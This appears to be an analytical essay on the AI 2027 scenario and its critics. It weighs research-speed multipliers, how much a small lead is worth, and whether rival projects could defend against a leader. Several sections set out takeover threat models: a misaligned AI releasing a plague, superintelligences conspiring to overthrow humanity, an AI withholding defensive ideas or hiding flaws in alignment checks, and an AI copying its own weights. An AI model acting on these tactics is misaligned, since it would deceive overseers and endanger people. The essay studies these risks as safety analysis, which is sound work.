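The multipliers are based on small surveys and a good deal of guessing. To get 25 for the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagined everyone at OpenBrain working 30 times faster. The chips don't speed up, so everyone has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would leave them at 60 percent of their speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for the leading companies, whose research uses more chips, and extrapolated to an overall speedup of 7, though their formula gives nearly 8. They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for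 every worker being as good as the best, and roughly halved the result because copies of one AI share its blind spots, which gave 26. An estimate from another survey gave 24, but multiplying separate guesses for each source of speedup gave 417, which they rejected as too high.

Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, whom the authors consulted, expected a slower takeoff. They put the first step at 0.55 years instead of 0.3, and the second at one year. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the forecast helped the authors space out the milestones but was mainly an account of their reasoning. By the time they made the forecast, changing the speed of the takeoff in the story would have taken too much work.

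### What a two-month lead is worth

AI 2027 follows only one project, OpenBrain, but we can estimate from its figures how much research a rival is missing. In mid-2026, DeepCent is six months behind. AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic research by a factor of only about 1.5, so DeepCent is missing about nine months of research at human speed. In August 2027, DeepCent is only two months behind, but that factor has risen from 10 in June to 25. If it rose smoothly, it averaged about 16, so DeepCent is missing about 33 months of research at human speed.

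| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent behind by | Research DeepCent is missing, at human pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | about 1.5 | 6 months | about 9 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 2 months | about 33 months |
| September 2027 | 50 | 2 months | about 56 months |

OpenBrain's advantage can grow even if DeepCent's lag stays at two months, like the constant three seconds between the cars in Kokotajlo's review. If DeepCent moves in August at the pace OpenBrain had in June, in October it will be where OpenBrain was in August.

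Having fewer chips would slow DeepCent down. If a tenth of the compute leaves a project at 40 percent of its speed, half the compute leaves it at about 76 percent. DeepCent would then need a month to do what OpenBrain did in a little over three weeks, and its lag would grow by about a week every month, to 2.7 months by November. In the race ending it is three months behind by then, so the story and the supplement agree fairly well. However, Kokotajlo and colleagues also write that DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace, which doesn't fit, because 10 is only 40 percent of 25, even before allowing for the missing chips.

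Diminishing returns limit the effect of the 33 months of research that DeepCent is missing. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's accounting, OpenBrain has about 15 years of research behind it when it builds the superhuman researcher in August. DeepCent then has about 12.3, so OpenBrain's total is 1.22 times as large. How much better its AIs are depends on r, the number of times the AIs' research ability doubles when total research doubles once. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for r is 4, which makes OpenBrain's AIs 1.22⁴ ≈ 2.2 times as useful as DeepCent's. That is close to the 2.5-fold difference between the multipliers in the story. Davidson estimated r at 2 in 2022 and at 1.2 in 2025. With r at 1.2, the same missing research would make OpenBrain's AIs only 27 percent more useful than DeepCent's.

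Much of the advantage therefore depends on r, and informed people disagree about its value. Davidson mostly measured how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that this misses abilities that old algorithms could never have reached with any amount of compute. They point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Davidson had doubled his estimate of r to allow for such abilities, but they thought he should have raised it more. They also report an argument by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for how much research depends on experiments and data.

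The gap closes if the leader can no longer improve its AI. An AI company with a fixed stock of chips may eventually find no better algorithms, and a follower two months behind would then reach the same level two months later. In September 2027 OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week and is about to exhaust what Agent-4's design allows, so it has to invent a new kind of AI to stay ahead. If it could not, its lead in months would be all the time it had to use its advantage.

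Some critics expect the multiplier to reach a limit. They argue from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer engineering, that if AIs can't speed up a task that takes a tenth of researchers' time, research as a whole can go at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that AIs can choose more valuable experiments, which speeds up progress even if each experiment takes as long as before. A participant in the discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* conceded this in part but maintained that the slowest step can still hold back a complex process. A limit would affect the race as well as the date of superintelligence. If no project could exceed a multiplier of 10, a two-month lead could never be worth more than 20 months of research, and that gap would matter less as both projects' research totals grew.

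### Chips, secrets and role-play

In Dean's compute forecast, OpenBrain has about 10 million H100-equivalents in 2027. In June it uses 6 percent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 percent, about four times as much, for experiments. By the same 40 percent figure, however, doubling its chips would make research only about 1.3 times as fast, so OpenBrain gains more from better AIs than from more chips.

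The two advantages can reinforce each other. Lifland told AXRP that two months is a very large lead in a fast takeoff, and that better AIs make each chip more valuable to the company that has them. The leader might therefore be able to buy its rivals' chips, which would consolidate compute without the Defense Production Act. But rivals might refuse to sell if they understood how much the chips would help the leader.

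A high multiplier also makes a theft more damaging. A country that stole Agent-1 in early 2026 could speed up its research by nearly 50 percent, and Agent-2 is far more useful a year later. OpenBrain's security is at the second of RAND's five levels in early 2026 and reaches the third, which is meant to stop insiders and the best criminal gangs, by the middle of the year. According to a note by Kokotajlo and colleagues, about 5 percent of the staff work on security but mostly cannot impose measures that would slow research. The US government does not catch the last Chinese spy until August 2027, after which DeepCent has to train its own models. The lead after August therefore depends on the security forecast as much as on the takeoff forecast, because a multiplier of 25 would help both sides if OpenBrain's weights kept leaking every few months.

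Keeping models secret also hides how large the lead is. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was competitive with o1, a model OpenAI had released the month before. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought the true gap was wider than a month, since OpenAI probably had a model about as good as R1 a few months before it released o1. Once AI makes research 25 times faster, a company that withholds a model for a month hides about two years of research at the pace without AI. Lifland thought closer competition would make companies release their models sooner.

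AI 2027 drew on tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and sometimes AIs. A facilitator describes a situation, the players decide what to do, and the facilitator tells them what happens next. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that the exercises had forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing such things, and compared their project to the US military's war games about Taiwan.

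The exercises lend some support to the political parts of AI 2027, because they can show what people with certain interests and limited information might do. If players in the president's role keep siding with the leading company, that is some reason to think the rivals' appeal for regulation would fail. A player may also think of a move that the scenario leaves out. But the exercises do not support the multipliers, because players cannot discover in a game whether AIs would make research 25 times faster, and somebody has to decide that for them. The 25 exercises are also not 25 independent tests, since they presumably shared many premises. And players who start a war in a game do not have to live with the results.

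Neither the exercises nor the forecasts explain why OpenBrain starts ahead. Lifland said the authors started writing in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be in front, and assumed it would stay there. The companies looked closer together by publication, but changing the premise would have meant rewriting the whole story.

### The correction and the new model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the original forecasts in December 2025. One reason was a mistake that Lifland described to AXRP. The forecast for the period before the superhuman coder had assumed that AIs with a multiplier of 2 would double the speed of progress. But a multiplier is relative to humans working at the same moment, and they too would have slowed down as discoveries became harder. In Lifland's extreme example, an AI with a multiplier of a million would make hardly any progress if algorithms were already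 almost as good as they could be. He credited Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal with pointing out problems in the forecast, though he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of work in general.

The takeoff forecast did not contain this mistake. It starts with an estimate of how long humans alone would need from the same point. That estimate already includes diminishing returns, so dividing it by the multiplier is valid. The correction mainly affects 2026 and early 2027, when AIs would speed up research less than originally forecast, and better AI assistants would give a company less of an advantage over its rivals. It doesn't change the calculation for August 2027, which still depends on guessed multipliers.

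The new model tracks software efficiency, which is how capable an AI a project gets from a given amount of training compute. Research raises efficiency, and more efficient software gives the AIs better research taste, so that they get more out of each experiment. Whether this loop runs away depends on two numbers:

- Beta is how many times a project's accumulated research must grow tenfold to make its software ten times as efficient.
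- M is how many tenfold increases in research effort the project gains, through better taste, when its software becomes ten times as efficient.

If M is greater than beta, each improvement brings more than enough extra research for the next one, and progress keeps accelerating until it reaches a physical limit. If M is smaller, improvements continue but the acceleration fades. A similar test in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* is whether doubling research effort would make algorithms at least twice as good. According to the article, past research suggests the answer could be no but is quite possibly yes.

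A simplified version of the model shows what each case means for a follower. Let K be a project's accumulated research, measured in suitable units. If taste is the only thing that improves, then

dK/dt = K^(M/β)

The exponent has the same role as r. Two projects with the same chips that start two months apart stay two months apart whatever the exponent is, but the exponent determines how far ahead in capability those two months put the leader.

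If M is twice beta, K in theory becomes infinite at a certain date. A year before that date, the follower has 86 percent as much research as the leader, and a month before it, only 33 percent. If M equals beta, the follower's share never changes. If M is half of beta, K grows with the square of time. The leader then has four times as much research as the follower four months after it starts, 1.23 times as much after 20 months, and 1.07 times as much after five years, so the follower can be patient. If the leader also has more chips, it goes through the same stages faster, and the lag in months grows too, even without runaway growth.

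With Lifland's parameters, M exceeds beta in 38 percent of the model's runs. M depends largely on how quickly AIs gain research taste as they become more capable, which Lifland said hardly anyone outside the companies had studied. Many runs reach superintelligence fairly soon even without runaway growth, but the median run takes five years to get there from an AI that can replace a company's human coders. Lifland's own median, which also reflects considerations outside the model, was two years, and he gave about a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more. The same step takes about nine months in AI 2027. A two-month lead is more than a fifth of nine months but only a twelfth of two years, so on Lifland's later view a rival two months behind is much more likely to go through most of the takeoff alongside the leader.

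### Leads in software, industry and the whole economy

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied the same feedback loop with other methods and concluded that AIs improving AI software might well overcome diminishing returns. They expected two main obstacles to slow progress: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a project can run at once, and each new generation of AI may take months to train. But they found plausible ways around both, since better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient.

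A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gave a probability of about 60 percent that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about 20 percent that it would fit in more than ten. At three years of progress per year, a two-month lead equals six months of progress at today's pace. At ten years per year, it equals 20 months. A six-month lead would be a solid commercial advantage, but it is hard to see how it could let one company dictate terms to everyone else. The follow-up describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, so its figures are rough estimates.

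Who benefits also depends on what the AIs improve. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish an explosion in software alone from one in which AIs also design better chips and eventually build more chip factories. They think a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company, because a project can use a better algorithm almost at once without anyone's help. An explosion across the whole industry would start more slowly and spread power among many countries and firms. AI 2027 is mostly about software in 2027, which helps explain why so few projects matter in it. If software progress stalled early, the leader would need chipmakers, power companies and foreign suppliers, all of whom could bargain with it or supply its rivals.

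Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, asked whether a country could turn a lead in AI into a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. If all countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But growth after AGI might be superexponential, with each doubling of output taking less time than the one before. In that case, the leader can pull away even though every other country follows the same growth path.

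In an invented example, an economy of size 1 takes twelve months to double, one of size 2 takes six, one of size 4 takes three, and so on. The leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1. The leader reaches 8 after nine months and 32 after eleven and a quarter. Just before the end of the year, it produces more than 99 percent of their combined output, while the follower has not yet reached 2. The mathematics is the same as for research when M exceeds beta, and it has the same weakness, because real economies would run into limits long before the leader's output became infinite. The follower could then catch up.

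Forethought concluded that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world in this way, but only if it tried hard to. The analysis leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, the response most expected by Katzke and Futerman and in "Superintelligence Strategy."

One reader of the essay's LessWrong version thought a head start of years would definitely be enough and one of months might be, provided that nobody attacked the leader or cut off its trade. The reader expected leaks to almost stop once AIs did all the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a workforce of AIs in a data center. This answers Hanson's old argument that information leaks, but only for a project that has already automated its research. In AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2 happens before then.

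## Would rivals stay close enough to matter? Critics and authors in 2025

A research lead decides the race only if the trailing projects can do nothing useful with the AI they already have. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argued that they could do a great deal. He expected AI to develop more slowly than in AI 2027, but for the sake of argument he accepted the scenario up to the point where the AI kills almost everyone. That July, Kokotajlo (2025) answered the essay passage by passage in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong, where several other researchers joined the discussion.

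### One side with superpowers

Buterin objected that in the race ending, the leading AI gains almost godlike economic and destructive power while everyone else's economy and defenses stay roughly where they are. He thought this contradicted other predictions in the same ending, including cures for cancer and aging by 2029, because people with medicine that good should be much harder to kill. He also argued that if the strongest AI can turn the world's fields and forests into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can at least install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

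He applied this to three ways an AI might attack. In AI 2027, the AI uses germs that spread unnoticed and then kill nearly everyone. Buterin thought clean air and early detection would probably prevent such a complete victory, though a biological war against an AI would still be extremely dangerous. He expected computer security to favor defenders in the long run, because they can also use AI to find and fix flaws. To resist manipulation, he wanted people to have AIs that ran on their own devices and were loyal only to them. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI only slightly less capable than the persuader.

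All three defenses require somebody outside the leading project to have strong AI and be free to use it. Buterin saw this, and one of his preconditions was that Consensus-1, the AI that wins in the race ending, must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security. He thought this could go either way, because governments might lazily hand the job to one contractor or might combine local and open-source technology. He was especially worried by the common belief that the only way forward is to build a single dominant AI, align it, and win the race with it.

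### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo shared that worry. He also agreed that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare fast enough for any particular attack, including one with biological weapons. He suspected that a real takeover would look more like a messy war than the clean strike in AI 2027, which he and his co-authors had kept short and simple.

He objected that no such rival would exist by 2028. He imagined the leading AIs and their companies spending that year buying up, partnering with or crushing their competitors, and he supposed that the American projects would merge in the race ending too, although this isn't in the published text. This would explain what happens to the other companies and their half of the world's AI compute, but he presented it only as how he pictured events and gave no further argument for it. DeepCent survives as a rival, but its AI is also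 misaligned, and he thought American leaders would be right not to trust a Chinese system to check an American one.

Kokotajlo feared that an aligned rival six months behind would lose, even if it survived until then. The stronger AI might find an attack the defenders had missed or a way to sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the takeoff.

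He also distinguished between surviving a first strike and winning a war. France might protect its power grid and networks from superintelligent hackers, but it would then have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. Buterin had sought to show only that the AI could be denied a clean victory, so they disagreed more about what would follow a first strike than about the strike itself.

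### Six months against the time it takes to build

Davidson replied that a delay of six months seemed fine, because building physical infrastructure on a large scale takes years, and so would an AI takeover. A simple comparison shows when he would be right. Suppose the leader needs A months to turn a new capability into an attack that could defeat everyone else. A follower reaches the same capability L months later and then needs D months to build a defense. The defense is ready in time if

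L + D < A, that is, if L < A − D.

In an invented example, the attack takes 36 months to build and the defense 24, so a follower building the defense can be almost a year behind and still finish first. But superintelligent AIs might make all construction faster. At four times the speed, the attack would take nine months and the defense six, and the follower would have to be less than three months behind. Faster construction shortens both projects but not the lag, so a fast industrial build-up favors the leader even when it speeds up attack and defense equally.

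The follower's chances are better given Buterin's point about the second-strongest AI. Fitting buildings with filters probably requires less intelligence than designing a new plague. If the leader's AI could have organized that work six months ago, a follower six months behind has an AI that can organize it now, so it can start its defense the same day the leader starts its attack. Governments can also begin this work before anyone has superintelligence, and Kokotajlo accepted that they would have more time for it if AI arrived later than 2027.

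Readers of Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who collected responses to AI 2027, argued about how fast such construction could go. One wrote that practically nobody who works on power plants, data centers, chip factories or mines expects economic growth of ten percent or more in the near term. In the scenario, by contrast, robot factories produce millions of robots a month in 2028. Slower construction would help a follower by lengthening the time between A and D. Another reader pointed out that much of the time spent developing a new weapon goes into software, so very good AI programmers could put new weapons in the field much sooner. That would shorten the attack but not the time needed to install filters.

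D also has to include the time people take to decide to act. Yudkowsky asked in the discussion why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of delusions brought on by AI, if defensive uses are supposed to keep pace with harmful ones. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defenses. Another participant guessed that fewer than one percent of people would prepare for a biological attack. These examples suggest that a defense AI could build in a month might wait years for funding, though they don't show that defense is technically difficult.

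Davidson is right about the attack on humanity, going by AI 2027's timeline. OpenBrain has Agent-5 in November 2027 and Consensus-1 doesn't kill people until 2030, so a company six months behind would have at least 20 months to build defenses. But the leader could stop that company without attacking humanity, by persuading a president to close it, customers to leave it, or its owners to sell. In the slowdown ending, the president needs only about a month to close five competitors. If something similar happened in the race ending, the follower would lose its independence before the six months were up.

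For Buterin and Davidson to be right, a physical takeover must be slow, and an aligned project must survive as an independent organization with permission, money and chips for defensive work. Kokotajlo's view requires that the leader remove or absorb its rivals within months, or that all of them be misaligned. His case for fast removal depends on a judgment about politics and markets, much as the failure of the rivals' appeal for regulation does in AI 2027. A high progress multiplier makes fast removal more plausible, because the leader's products would be so much better, but it would not by itself stop a court, a legislature or a rich competitor from resisting.

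### Could the leader's own AI build the defenses?

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued against Buterin that if OpenBrain has no independent rival left, the only strong AIs available for defensive work are its own and their allies. Those AIs could fail to invent a defensive technology that would prevent a takeover, or supply a bad version of it.

Davidson thought people might notice if an AI held back defensive ideas. OpenBrain's employees, who don't want to die, could ask an early model for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the model had left out, the employees would have some evidence that it was holding back, and they could train it not to. Davidson doubted that OpenBrain would make this much effort, and wasn't sure how much it would help.

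Kokotajlo compared OpenBrain's employees in 2028 to the public watching OpenAI in 2025. He thought outside experts could easily list ten good ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that OpenAI was quite plausibly pursuing none of them. But nobody treats this as proof of bad intent, because people disagree about what the company ought to do. A misaligned AI could likewise make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would work.

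Finnveden answered that the comparison depends on how many people apply pressure. A few nonprofits can't move OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society together could, and he thought employees united against their own AI would be more like the latter. Kokotajlo conceded this for a company in which everyone distrusted Agent-5, but he had pictured leaders who trusted it and were preoccupied with China, with only a few suspicious employees further down. Davidson's test can work if everyone distrusts the AI, but it has little chance in the company Kokotajlo pictured, because no one with authority would order it.

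Lifland thought weaker outside groups could also help by working out how to test an AI's alignment. In his view, whether people in 2028 could do this mattered more than whether they could build an aligned AI of their own. Agent-5 and its allies would have to keep everyone from discovering such a test. He thought a superintelligence could probably do so, but that having to do so might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat better than people. An academic group far behind the frontier might therefore still matter if it found a reliable test in time.

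### What safety costs a company

Having several close competitors helps against a misaligned AI only if at least one of them has an AI that people can trust. Kokotajlo thought this unlikely in a race. He expected the extra work needed to align an AGI, which he called an "alignment tax", to set a company back more than three months.

Together with his other estimates, this makes even his hopeful case look fragile. If three American companies are level and one does the safety work, that company falls more than three months behind, outside the range he hoped for. If it started three months behind, it would end up more than six months behind, and he considered six probably too large a lag. A leader that wants to do the work and stay first needs a lead of more than three months, which already puts its rivals too far back for the hopeful case. A close race therefore makes each company less willing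 to do the safety work it would need to act as a defender, even though the race keeps more companies in a position to become one.

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its two-month lead over DeepCent by switching to a safer model. That loss is smaller than Kokotajlo's estimate, and OpenBrain recovers with government support that an ordinary competitor would not have.

Kokotajlo didn't explain in the exchange how he reached his figure of three months, and it could be far off in either direction. Safety research may speed up along with other research. If making an AI safe would take humans five years and AIs did the work 25 times faster, the work would delay the company by less than two and a half months. But the company would have to rely on AIs it had not yet shown to be safe, and checking their work properly might take most of the time saved.

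If Davidson is right that six months is tolerable, a company can accept this delay and still protect people. He concluded that Buterin's argument should make everyone more comfortable with only one company solving alignment. He also gave it as another reason to oppose a single AGI project, as he and Hadshar had in their note. If one merged project fails to align its AI, no independent company is left that could succeed.

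Kokotajlo said he wanted international coordination to govern AGI. He called this arrangement one hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. A reader with a background in political science thought the Council was a poor model because the United States and China can each veto anything it proposes.

### Would several AIs protect people or join forces?

Demski thought Buterin's argument depended on a future with many more independent AIs than AI 2027 describes, and that more companies might not provide it. Even hundreds or thousands of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. A model can also pick up another model's behavior when that model's output gets into its training data, so competing companies could all make the same mistake.

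The effect on the benefit of numbers is easy to calculate. Suppose each company has a 20 percent chance of building an aligned AI. If five companies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent.

If the companies share every mistake, the chance is still 20 percent, the same as with one company. If the two situations are equally likely, it is about 44 percent. This is the counterpart of the urn argument against Davidson and Hadshar's note. More companies mean more chances of a protective system as well as a dangerous one, and shared methods weaken both effects.

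Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds make almost every important decision. Copies of one model share its values, so counting companies or copies would exaggerate the number of independent judgments.

Finnveden worried that if there were several superintelligences and all were misaligned, they would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. He thought the US government might well buy military AI from several suppliers, which would at least prevent any single AI from commanding everything. But AIs with entirely separate histories could still all be misaligned, and he expected that as they became more capable, it would become extremely hard to deny them every chance to conspire.

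Davidson asked why misaligned AIs would conspire when one of them could side with people instead. A single informer could expose the rest, and people can openly offer it a reward. A commenter called GideonF suggested that one misaligned AI might help humanity defeat two others in return for 80 percent of all future resources. A conspiracy of three would give it only a third. If it cares only about its expected share, it should therefore prefer the human offer when that offer is more than about 42 percent as likely to deliver as the conspiracy. With five conspirators, each expecting a fifth, the threshold falls to 25 percent. Larger conspiracies give each member more reason to defect, which favors having many AIs, provided that people can make a credible offer.

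The main disagreement was whether people can do so. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, said that humans could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that it was keeping one, so it would betray them once it no longer needed them. Ruthenis added that any checking tool it gave them would contain a hidden flaw. Davidson answered that humans have legal institutions they are committed to upholding, whereas conspirators have to trust partners who are already lying and breaking the law. He compared the conspirators to revolutionaries who turn on one another after taking power. He also said that an AI might accept far less than 80 percent if extra resources mattered less to it the more it had.

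Finnveden agreed that such offers were worth trying. But he thought humans were less than 50% likely to make a large enough one, even if it would save them. He thought the AIs would look for an arrangement that left each of them some bargaining power after the takeover, so that none had to rely on promises. He also doubted that people could judge between very capable AIs accusing each other of treachery. Davidson thought some evidence would be easy to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy its own weights to an outside computer. He accepted that AIs would probably become better than people at pursuing useful deals, but added that only a few humans would need to approve the offer.

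Gatlen argued in *AI 2027 Response*, posted on LessWrong, that AIs too might find it hard to make a deal. In the race ending, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart jointly design a successor that serves them both. The weaker AI would have to check that the stronger one had not cheated in the design, much as a used-car buyer has to worry about defects only the seller knows about. Combining two sets of values might take years even if somebody knew how to do it, and the delay could make people suspicious or let a third AI catch up.

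Gatlen considered a simpler bargain. Suppose open conflict had a 50 percent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 percent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10 percent chance of leaving its rival in control. They could instead hold a lottery with an 80 percent chance of deleting the rival and a 20 percent chance of deleting Agent-5, which would double each one's chance of winning. But no stronger party could enforce the deletion, and neither AI could be sure that the other had not kept a copy of itself. If Gatlen is right, the two AIs may fight instead of sharing the world. That would break up the conspiracy but might not make people any safer, because they would live near the AIs' targets.

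His argument is also a reason not to ignore a weaker AI. He suggested that China's AI might persuade Beijing to threaten American laboratories or bomb their data centers, or convince the world to shut down both systems. He guessed there was about a 70 percent chance that it could cause enough trouble to make Agent-5 prefer a deal, if bargaining itself had no drawbacks. The threat he described depends on the AI's influence over a powerful government, which it might have even if it was months behind in research.

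### The missing American companies

Other critics rejected the premise that one American company would leave the rest behind. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from April 2025, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised the scenario and also feared losing control of AI, but he called it very wrong to treat the field as one front-runner with competitors at least three months behind. He thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together and would stay that way.

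He argued that the leader's progress helps trailing companies keep up, because researchers change employers and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. OpenAI had once held a clear lead and lost it, and he expected the same forces to continue. He predicted that in January 2027 competitors would be training agents less than two months behind the best one. In August, when AI 2027 depicts OpenBrain running the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data center, he expected several such "countries" and no clear leader.

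One of AI 2027's authors replied that their tabletop exercises didn't treat the American companies as a single group, and that over the previous six months he had come to see the race as closer than he had thought. He still considered the scenario's assumption reasonable. Even if the companies were level because OpenAI had faltered, he expected regression to the mean to put one company a couple of months ahead again within a few years. That is a fair guess if leads of a couple of months are typical. But regression to the mean also shrinks unusually large leads, so it can't explain why one company would become dominant. To become dominant, the leader would need AIs that speed up its research faster than its ideas spread to rivals.

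In a passage that Gatlen quotes, Alexander wrote that most industries have a technological leader, if only by a few months, and that in a very fast takeoff even a small lead becomes a large gap in capability. Gatlen found the story inconsistent on this point, because if a lead of a few months is enough to make Anthropic and Google DeepMind irrelevant, it should make DeepCent irrelevant too.

In the scenario, China stays close by stealing Agent-2, but Harms and Gatlen both doubted that the theft would happen so early. Harms thought China would rather use its spies to collect training methods, because a company like Meta could be expected to release a free model about as good as Agent-1 within months. Gatlen thought China would probably save its access for a later, more valuable model.

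Harms did accept a single Chinese project, because he thought Beijing would probably combine its companies. After about six months of pooling, he thought, China might be level with the divided Americans or even ahead through better algorithms, despite its shortage of chips. In his version, reports of a Chinese lead around October 2027 prompt the White House to push the American companies together, so the merger follows a loss of the lead, as it does in the slowdown ending. He expected the merger to go slowly because employees would stay loyal to their own companies and chief executives. Gatlen added that the owners of Google, Meta and xAI had enough political influence to stop a government from favoring one company or combining them all.

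Secrecy was another weak point. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research. Harms argued that companies must keep releasing models to attract researchers and investors, and he expected a product as good as Agent-2 on the market by May 2027, with a comparable one from Google. One of Mowshowitz's readers wanted a scenario in which an economic downturn leads investors to insist that OpenBrain sell Agent-2 and use its chips to serve customers instead of for research. Rivals would then have a product to study, and the public might become alarmed soon enough to demand regulation. This seems the most practical objection to the idea that the lead would keep growing, because a company that depends on outside money for its next data center may not be free to withhold its best product.

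The same reader doubted the broader assumption that a small group could keep making the decisions alone. Another complained that everyone outside the United States and China behaves like a background character in a video game. A third tried to imagine alternatives, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buying the chipmaker Nvidia, or France abandoning its regulations and reserving ten gigawatts of power for AI. He thought the first had almost no chance of happening and offered the second mostly to show how much a latecomer would have to change. His examples support the claim that few countries can build a leading project by 2027, though a country can also influence the race through its factories, data centers or laws.

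*AGI Probably Not 2027*, by the pseudonymous SE Gyges, was the most hostile critique. Gyges took OpenBrain to be OpenAI and read the story as a version of OpenAI's business plan, in which the government eliminates the company's competitors and hands over their hardware. Gyges also pointed out that Chinese AI is always misaligned in *AI 2027* while American AI has some chance of being safe, which makes AI safety and American victory the same goal. That observation fits both endings, but the charge about motives is weak, because Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety and the *AI 2027* team said they meant to show an incompetent government overrun by corporate lobbyists.

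Part of Gyges's case also rested on misreading the 50 percent speed-up in early 2026 to mean that OpenBrain was moving 50 percent faster than its competitors. The figure compares OpenBrain only with itself, and Gyges admitted the mistake when a reader pointed it out. Another LessWrong reader thought Gyges was wrong to equate OpenBrain with OpenAI, but still considered the disappearance of the other American companies the assumption most likely to stand out to an informed reader.

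Gyges worried that people would take the story mainly as a warning about China. Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read AI 2027, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he didn't know whether the United States could pause if an AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause too. One commenter was somewhat reassured that Vance had not dismissed a pause outright, and pointed out that Washington had viewed new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade. Vance did not mention the other American companies in his answer, although Harms thought several of them would be close enough to overtake whichever one stopped.

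## Scenarios and arguments of 2025 without a two-country race

When Vance expressed doubt about a pause, he assumed that China was racing. Other authors in 2025 treated a two-country race as one possibility among several, and some thought it was the wrong description of what was happening.

### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND knew "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy" and AI 2027, and wanted policymakers to consider a wider range of outcomes. Their paper, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), sorts futures by how centralized AGI development is and by who gains power from it.

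| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The contest in AI 2027 most resembles the Cold War 2 scenario, in which the United States and China build roughly equal AGI and each tries to deny the other chips and research. RAND classifies this scenario as decentralized development because two powers end up with AGI, and as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge.

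In Pavel and colleagues' account, the number of actors with AGI depends mostly on cost and policy. If AGI needs enormous compute, few can afford it, and export controls on chips reduce the number further. An unexpected breakthrough could make AGI cheap. Companies can also spread a finished model widely by publishing its weights. In The Wild Frontier, every barrier fails, so criminals and political radicals have AGI as well as governments. Cold War 2 assumes that AGI stays expensive but that export controls fail to stop China.

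RAND's pair of scenarios suggests that whether a government lets trailing projects exist may depend on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In the coalition scenario, defensive uses keep pace with offensive ones, and the US government lets companies and allies develop AGI fairly freely. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding software vulnerabilities than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of development. Buterin and Kokotajlo also argued about attack and defense, but their question was whether a trailing project could defend people against the leader's AI.

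First place in research also matters less in some of these futures than in AI 2027. In Authoritarian Advantage, China gains power by adopting AI across its society faster than the United States and by selling surveillance technology and infrastructure abroad. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether leading in AI brings a geopolitical advantage, since a fast follower might get most of the benefits, but it might also lack the chips to catch up. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China's belief that it is falling permanently behind is enough to make it consider force, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor, regardless of what AGI can actually do.

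The grid classifies scenarios loosely. It puts the AGI Coup in the row for one actor, even though several companies build AGIs in that scenario, and the AGIs then cooperate to take power from people. The team tested its futures in 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, but chose them for their impact rather than their probability, so the grid can't show how likely a two-country race is. It does separate the number of projects from the question of who benefits, which AI 2027 combines in a single plot.

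### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also makes concentration one of its two main variables. The other is whether AI that automates research causes rapid progress or progress levels off. The set has five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | Progress in AI | Leading projects | Why there are that many |
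|---|---|---|---|
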